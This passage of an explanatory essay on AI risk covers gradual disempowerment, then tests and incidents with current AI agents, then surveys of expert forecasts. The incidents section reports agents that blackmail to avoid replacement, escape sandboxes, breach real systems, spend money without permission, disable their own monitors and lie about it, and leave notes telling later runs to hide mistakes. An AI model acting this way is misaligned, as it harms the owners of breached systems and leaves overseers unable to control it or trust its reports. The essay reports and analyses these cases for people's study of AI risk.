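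Peace therefore requires a commitment that still binds the AI after it has become stronger. Limits on the computing power it controls might be enough. If these limits kept its chance of winning below 85%, a sufficiently generous deal could still give people more than the 32 they expect from fighting now. An AI whose goals people could reliably inspect might also be able to make a believable promise. People can also delay creating the stronger party until they know how to bind it, an option rival countries usually lack, but competition between laboratories makes this harder.

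### Losing influence without a fight

People might also lose control without any attack or wish to harm them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need them. If AI replaced people in most roles, the influence people have through their work would disappear, and their influence as voters and buyers would weaken with it.

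Competition could drive the change even if most people disliked it. Suppose half the firms in an industry keep people in charge of decisions and grow by 5% a year, while the other half let AI decide and grow by 10%. After 30 years, the firms run by people make up only a fifth of the industry. This could happen without any firm attacking another, and even if every AI did exactly what its owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

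Governments have also depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people willing to staff the police. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and they would find it harder to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on taxing their people.

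They make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs that ruin the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If machines could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

These systems might not correct one another. If wages collapsed, governments could tax AI to support people. But people would then depend on the state at the same time that the state stopped depending on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

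Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how governments behave. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. The subsistence example is a case of absolute disempowerment without theft or violence.

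Property rights for AI might reduce the danger of war but speed up this loss of influence. If AI systems owned 1% of all wealth and increased it by 20% a year while human wealth grew by 5%, they would own half of all wealth after about 34 years. They would also grow stronger during that time, which would bring back the bargaining problem.

### Could people stop it?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI, considers the objection that these corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment. It answers that governments can tax the returns from automation and share them out, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer to the worry about income. On political power, it assumes that voting would still matter if states no longer needed their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

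The record of rentier states is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. *Position* (2026) accepts the disempowerment argument and proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Both countries are fairly rich, though their citizens have little political power, so they look more like examples of relative disempowerment. Acting early still seems sensible, since voters can more easily demand such a tax while the economy depends on them.

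A different objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that could slow it down. Workers can organise, voters can change their minds, and countries can adopt AI at different speeds or restrict it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI, perhaps set off just by the expectation of its arrival, and therefore considers a smooth loss of human power unlikely.

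This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. Resistance might produce sensible laws, but it might also persuade frightened governments to automate their police sooner. It would also have to succeed in enough countries, because those that restricted AI could fall behind those that did not. AI that was loyal to ordinary users could support resistance by warning them about what they were giving up and helping them organise.

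People can also disagree about how much delegation should count as disempowerment. They already hand many decisions to doctors, pilots and central banks without losing control of society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A government that uses AI to collect taxes but could replace the system within a year does not meet this test. It would come much closer if its army, courts and power stations all depended on AI that nobody could replace or switch off.

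## Tests and incidents: how current AI systems behave

Theories of conflict between people and AI rest on assumptions about what the AI wants and how it acts when people get in its way. Existing systems offer some evidence on both. In a controlled test, researchers set up a tempting situation and count how often a system misbehaves. This gives a rate, but the situation may hardly ever arise in ordinary use. Incidents are unplanned, and their rate is usually unknown because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, relies mostly on public reports, so it could be missing much more severe incidents that companies never noticed or reported.

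### Goal conflicts in imaginary companies

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Each model had a harmless business goal. According to beSpacific's summary, *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers then had the company either plan to replace the model with a newer one or change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

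Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known scenario, which comes from an earlier test of Claude Opus 4. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Models from every developer tested acted maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. This fits the argument that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to rule out harmless alternatives, and a real workplace usually offers several. The study shows that models from different companies can behave this way, but gives little idea of how often they would in practice. It also doesn't show that the models had lasting goals of their own, since the researchers supplied the goals.

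### Working for the grader

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

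*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

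| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often in the second case, when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions instead tended to do what they believed the grader would reward, and this effect was much stronger in the later version. Before it saw the documents, the later version already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises, and it became honest when it believed honesty would score well.

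The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose on average during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

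This is another case of the principal–agent problem, with the model as a worker who does whatever the inspector checks. Even without any intent to harm, such a model could be dangerous because it could pass every safety test and then behave differently where nobody was grading it. Punishing its mistakes might only teach it more about what graders look for. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. They also used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, so the rates do not describe the model that the public used.

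### Temptation outside the sandbox

AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. In the test, a model works on routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish them.

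Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. They tried simple measures, including explaining the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, and these cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

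Ordinary work gives models much less incentive for misuse than these scenarios do, but models do a great deal of it. If one task in a thousand gave a similar incentive, and misuse occurred in 3% of those tasks, there would still be 30 cases per million tasks.

Some tests have affected the outside world. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

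Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search found only three of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

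Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

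### The cases OpenAI has published

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June, though the company often discovered or disclosed them months later. Several happened during training or internal testing, so not all of them are evidence about the products customers use. Disclosure is voluntary, and the number of published cases doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

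The table groups the main kinds of behaviour. It draws on Forlini's (2026) report, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, and on OpenAI's account of a related incident in July.

| What agents did | Explanation offered |
|---|---|
| Took data, or spent money, without permission | The model was "highly persistent" in one case, and an automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong |
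| Exchanged messages through unapproved channels | Habits from training in teamwork probably carried over to tasks meant for one agent |
| Invented figures or a citation | The agent could not find the figures, or had no source to satisfy an instruction to cite one |
| Left notes telling later runs to hide problems | The aim was to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour |
| Left notes rejecting subservience to people | No cause reported; an OpenAI researcher called the notes relatively infrequent but worth investigating |

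In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The agent questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. In another case, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

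The Australian government revealed a similar case in September. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, during a health research task in June. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister said it was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI did not name the website in the hospital-bed case, so it is unclear whether the two cases were the same event.

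Four days after the count reached 19, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how both treated routine instructions as permission. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to stop security alerts. The other removed its monitor to match an example program, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents tended to evade monitoring.

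### Over-persistence or a deeper conflict

The evidence of over-persistence is strongest in the July incident, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that seemed impossible and offered no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one the models had solved before.

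Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. Their days of hacking therefore did not improve their scores. This looks more like the bargaining example, in which fights start because one side misjudges the situation, than like the calculating AI in models of conflict.

Some agents refused to join in, and one objected to a plan to contact a stranger for access. Others dropped their doubts when another agent told them to proceed. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. If the agents had shared a settled aim of defeating their overseers, these ordinary measures would probably have helped less, unless the agents were hiding that aim.

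In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi takes the opposing view and sees an early form of the power-seeking that theorists predicted. On this view, a model that gets around its restrictions to finish a task is fundamentally misaligned, and reducing practical incidents does not fix the underlying problem.

The two readings are closer than they sound. The imaginary paperclip maker is also a case of over-persistence, and the owner of a hacked computer is harmed whether or not the agent meant well. The readings differ in what should happen as developers respond. If the problem is poor judgement about when to stop, clearer rules and training that rewards stopping should keep reducing it, as they have in some tests. If models are learning that restrictions are obstacles, they may instead get better at avoiding detection. The notes about hiding mistakes and the false denial about the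 monitor fit the second explanation better than the first.

None of these cases establishes that a model had a lasting hostile goal. Good evidence would be a model pursuing the same harmful aim across unrelated tasks, even when doing so lowered its score. The notes in which a model rejected subservience come closest, since they addressed its future work and appeared 27 times in one training run. But a model can write such a note without consistently acting on it.

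### Models that suspect a test

The falling rates in Anthropic's sandbox tests are reassuring only if models behave the same way when they don't think anyone is testing them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's investigations also found that Mythos 5.2 was more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models.

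A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic therefore examined the models' internal activity for signs that suspicion had affected a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

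The effect of suspecting a test could be small or very large. A model might misbehave in 3% of test runs overall, but only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in 5.3% of the rest, and if it suspects one in 95% of runs, that rate rises to 60%. Nobody has shown that real models divide their behaviour this neatly, but a low overall rate alone cannot rule it out.

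A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use. It might treat the blackmail scenario as fiction, for example, and play the role it thinks the story calls for. That would be only partly reassuring, because such a model will sometimes mistake a real situation for fiction. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been led to expect a simulation, but the systems they entered were real.

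Predictions about much more capable systems are harder still. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It also warns that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The theory of conflict gives another reason for caution. AI has almost no chance of seizing control today, so a system that would try only if it had a good chance of success would cooperate for now, just as one that would never try would.

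## What economists, forecasters and AI researchers expect

Nobody can test AI that doesn't exist yet or observe an economy that runs on it, so researchers have asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters what they expect. Their answers are opinions, and most won't be checked for decades. But surveys can show how common a view is and whether people who disagree are answering the same question.

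### What economists forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists worked for AI companies or in policy research. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament. The survey took eight hours on average.

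Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all of those that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% |
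| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14% |

They then forecast US economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that a particular scenario had come true.

| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49 after rapid progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
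| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The US economy grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and most official and private forecasts for the next few years are close to 2%. The economists therefore expect AI to raise growth a little. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect growth of 3.5% a year, a rate the US last exceeded over a decade in 1992–2001. That growth would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast.

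They expect larger changes in workforce participation and wealth inequality. If AI progresses rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the workforce, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, although their own calculation gives 60%.

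Growth of 3.5% seems low for an economy whose machines have outperformed people at most tasks for 15 years. Korinek and Suh's model of full automation gives 18%, and even Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, suggest 4–5%. The economists could be right if firms adopt AI slowly or if some essential work still needs people. To explain their forecast, they most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity and computers, but they also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips.

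The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, looked separately at the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. According to its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, these respondents tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs. Some doubted that US GDP would still mean much in such a world, because the economy might expand into space or the US might no longer exist.

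Only 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. They had hoped to include many well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the final 69 came from that group. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for this had little effect on the results, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for any differences in opinion between the people who responded and those who didn't. The answers also predate most of the 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

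### Forecasts from inside the AI industry

AI insiders often publish much higher figures. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart of forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham. Nearly all the economists and institutions on it expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, while the insiders' forecasts are much higher, some at 30%. AI Frontiers found a similar range, from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year over the next decade.

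The chart shows people who chose to publish a forecast, and they may not be typical. The AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 5.3% in the late 2040s, even after rapid progress. Double-digit forecasts may therefore be more common among prominent insiders than among people who work on AI in general. However, only 27 of the specialists surveyed worked for AI companies, and people who expect the world to change within three years may have been less willing to spend a working day on a survey.

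Economists also disagree with one another about how much AI will raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects a substantially larger increase than Daron Acemoglu does. Fortune (2026) reported Acemoglu's view that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside programming. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including Nobel laureates, warned in an open letter that AI's impact could eclipse that of the Industrial Revolution. Feedbagel's *What Economists Are Missing About AI* links to an article about this warning and another in which hundreds of economists admit to "driving in the fog".

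The letter and the survey are compatible. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance can reasonably warn about it and still give 2.5% as a median forecast, because the median does not depend on how extreme the unlikely outcomes are.

AI researchers also disagree about whether AI will soon take over their own work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided on the timing, the risks and whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

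Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than his colleagues did, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

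The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues infer that the use of AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches 2^0.8. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and by the same calculation, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times.

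Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends. If AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic points to late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on measurements from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group has also changed its dates before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

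These forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't directly conflict with the economists' growth forecasts, because physical work could still limit growth. The 35–65% isn't directly comparable with the economists' 14% either, because the economists' rapid scenario also requires capable robots. But that scenario allows three more years, so there is probably still a large disagreement about capability.

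### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known figures on the danger from AI come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which included several differently worded questions about extinction. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

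The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If the lower half of the group averaged 2%, for example, the upper half must have averaged about 30%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Opinions are very rarely spread this widely, and no single number represents them well, although the survey is often summed up as "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of doom".

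AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, says that another round took place in 2024 and lists its results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That result can't replace the 2023 figures, because it doesn't show how likely the researchers think extinction is. Someone who put the chance at 2% might want to slow down, and someone who put it at 30% might oppose slowing down if they thought a less careful country would take the lead.

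In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

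### Estimates by named people

Many AI researchers have publicly stated their p(doom). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates of 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

Several more estimates appeared in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that he spoke out after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described a new wave of questions about p(doom) after his warning. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving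 systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own estimate "ridiculously high". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists two higher figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and conditions | Date reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2025 |
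| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period given | October 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | September 2026 |
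| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2025 |

Others describe the risk without numbers. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The figures in the table are hard to compare because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years would be 33% a year. But Williams's figure applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance that regulation would remove the danger, the overall estimate would be 35%. The people in the table are also not a representative sample, because journalists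 are more likely to report a researcher who expects extinction than one who has no strong opinion.

Kauk put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, but their answers varied less.

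The models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the 2023 survey, so their answers should not be counted as 241 more expert opinions. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The answers may also mislead people who ask a chatbot about the risk into thinking that experts agree on 10%.

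### The effect of the question and of who answers it

Part of the disagreement about danger comes from differences in the questions. The 2023 question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and set no time limit, while Hubinger's estimate was about AI killing everyone within ten years. Someone who thought the risk was a constant 0.5% a year would answer 5% for the next decade and 31% for the years up to 2100.

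Survey answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a version of the 2023 question. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. But the event survey also asked about "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges instead of letting people write a number, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

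Even a small tendency for worried people to answer more often can distort a survey with few replies. If 20% of researchers are very worried about AI and are three times as likely to respond as the rest, they will make up 43% of the responses. The bias could also go the other way, if people who think AI is about to transform the world are too busy working on it to respond. Differences in who responds probably explain some of the gap between groups, but not the range from 0% to 70% among researchers who answered the same question in the same survey.

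### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find the beliefs behind that gap, and their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Experts in the other see advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape human control.

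The table shows how many respondents overall agreed with each of five statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
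| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The groups differ surprisingly little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much more on whether people could still switch it off. The main dispute therefore seems to be whether people will stay in control of AI that resists them. Current incidents don't settle this, because developers have so far been able to shut down agents that misbehaved.

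Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about why AI might seek power. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field concludes that better explanations could reduce the disagreement.

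Field's explanation may reverse cause and effect. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and some make a career of it. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme that Field also took part in. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about how machine learning works in practice, so a sceptic could argue that they would worry less if they knew more about real systems. One test of Field's explanation would be to teach the arguments to a random group of sceptics and see whether they changed their minds.

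### Why arguments change so few minds

In a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts many questions, including how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Participants saw each other's arguments and could win money for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand its views.

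| Median probability of growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The gap widened from fivefold to tenfold. The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying each other's views. Each had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

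The author of the essay in *Asterisk*, who doubts that growth will become explosive, blames the arguments on both sides for being weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and explosive growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to move. Most of what people believe about the future of the economy comes from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. The same points about bottlenecks and slow adoption came up in an earlier debate in the magazine, between Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*

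Under probability theory, two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose a superforecaster gives explosive growth a 2.5% chance and an AI expert gives it 25%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecaster should move to 5% and the expert to 40%. To reach the expert's original 25%, the superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would end up at 96% and nearly 100%, and their starting points would hardly matter. A few years of growth above 10% might be evidence that strong, but another growth model would not be.

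This explanation fits the tournament well, but it doesn't show which starting belief is better. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a year or so, but no one's forecasts about 2100 can be checked yet. A forecaster who always predicts that things will go on much as before will score well in most years, but would have missed a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

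Cunningham has argued that the two sides mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues instead found that most of the variation in their experts' long-run forecasts came from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The median forecasts are consistent with this. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 raises the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5%. The AI specialists' median under the same assumption is 5.3%, and this 1.8-point gap between the groups is larger than the one-point change in the economists' forecast.

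The method may exaggerate this, however, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the long-run forecasts are for 2045–49. Two people who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 could disagree completely about how much AI improves in the following 15 years, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. A survey that specified AI's abilities in 2045 would be a fairer test.

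### Fast growth and catastrophe are separate questions

People who expect AI to transform the economy tend to take its dangers more seriously, because both require very capable AI, though some people expect one without the other. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought explosive growth much more likely than superforecasters did, and Kauk notes that superforecasters and specialists also differed roughly tenfold on the risk of extinction.

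| | Less worried about catastrophe | More worried about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expect ordinary growth | Most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Expect very fast growth | Robin Hanson | Jakub Growiec |

Hanson and Growiec both have models in which automation brings very fast growth, but Hanson thinks shared laws could keep the peace, while Growiec considers extinction the default outcome of unrestricted development. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want the industry to pause.

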